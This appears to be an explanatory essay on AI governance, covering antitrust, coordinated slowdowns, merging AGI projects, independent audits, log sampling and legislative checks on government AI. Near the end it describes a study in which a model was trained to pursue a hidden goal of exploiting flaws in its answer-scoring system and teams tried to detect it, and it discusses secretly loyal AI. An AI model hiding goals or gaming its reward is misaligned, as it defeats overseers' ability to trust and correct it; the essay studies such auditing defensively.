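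In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented the views of antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted guidance. If Congress did write an exemption, it could list the permitted topics, require the minutes to be made public after a delay, and have the exemption expire after a year. A market-share test would be less useful. According to aicentral, the International Center for Law & Economics has suggested a 25% threshold for research collaborations, but Anthropic and OpenAI together had 67% of business spending on model access in Menlo's survey.

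The cleanest solution is for the government to set the limit, so that developers don't have to agree on one. A regulation would also bind companies that refused to cooperate, and American law generally lets competitors lobby for one together. The risk is that they would shape it to suit themselves. An unsigned post written from Anthropic's point of view, which The Code archived, says the company wants limits on only the best models. Under such a rule, if a leader four months ahead moved at half speed and its rivals didn't slow down, they would catch up in eight months. That would disperse the market, but more developers would then have the most dangerous models. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leader's position.

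Any limit also needs a way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that satellites could count the missiles covered by Cold War treaties, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether it is training a new model or answering questions. Even when everyone complies, slowing AI makes patients and businesses wait longer for whatever benefits better AI would have brought.

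Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes principles for legislation and lists Anthropic's voluntary steps. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei presents his five main elements as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. Bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and tests before release, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam in *United States*.

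### One project or several?

Some people would go further than a joint slowdown and merge the leading developers into one national or international project. That project would have no domestic rival to race against and fewer sites to guard. If spies have a 10% chance each year of stealing from each of four projects, they have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once that year. A merged project with the same defences would face a 10% risk, although it would attract more spies and have more to lose. The Manhattan Project was a single secret programme, and the Soviet Union still obtained its bomb design.

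In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that merging Western projects into one would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. They are unsure whether merging would reduce racing, since China might speed up in response. Four projects are more likely than one to include a leader who would abuse power. But that leader would face three others with AI nearly as good, and people inside a project that behaved badly could take their skills and evidence to a comparable one, which they couldn't do if there were only one project.

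An international project could let governments check one another. Intelsat, a satellite organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964, is one possible model. The United States began with 61% of the ownership and later accepted a minority of the votes. But a country leading in AI would give up a much greater military advantage than control of communications satellites, so it would have less reason to share.

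### Checks on whoever is in charge

Outside auditors can limit the abuse of power even if only one developer remains. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. However, those supervisors don't depend on the bank for their income, whereas a company that chooses its own auditor can usually replace it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, Accenture would risk losing $200 million a year by displeasing Anthropic. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the developer. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

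Audits can also protect incumbents, because an audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. A $20 million audit would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million, but almost none of Anthropic's. Exempting small developers, as California does for some of its rules, reduces this problem.

Separation of duties requires more than one person to approve a high-stakes action, such as retraining a model that the army uses. If three officers must approve, each has a 5% chance of going along with an abuse, and they decide independently, the chance that all three go along is one in 8,000. But a chief executive who can dismiss anyone who refuses can keep replacing officers until three agree.

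Logs can help auditors uncover abuses that get past these officers. Suppose a plot needs 200 requests to a powerful model and auditors read a random 1% of all logged requests. They would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the plot's requests, though they might not recognise it. The developer must not be able to alter the logs, and the auditors must protect the private information in them.

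A ban on AI that is secretly loyal to one person depends on tests that can detect such loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. The goal was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, and a plotter might hide loyalty to a person more carefully. Auditors should therefore examine the training data and the record of who changed it, as well as the finished model.

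Governments need similar checks on their own AI. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* observes that much of the debate since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has been about what the executive may do with AI, such as whether it may use language models in lethal autonomous weapons. Requiring the legislature's approval before a major deployment would keep the executive from making that decision alone. It would also slow the government down, and in an emergency a president would have a good argument for an exception. A president who wanted to replace soldiers or officials with personally loyal AI would also control the agencies that enforce a ban on such AI, so the legislature and courts would need their own auditors and copies of the logs.
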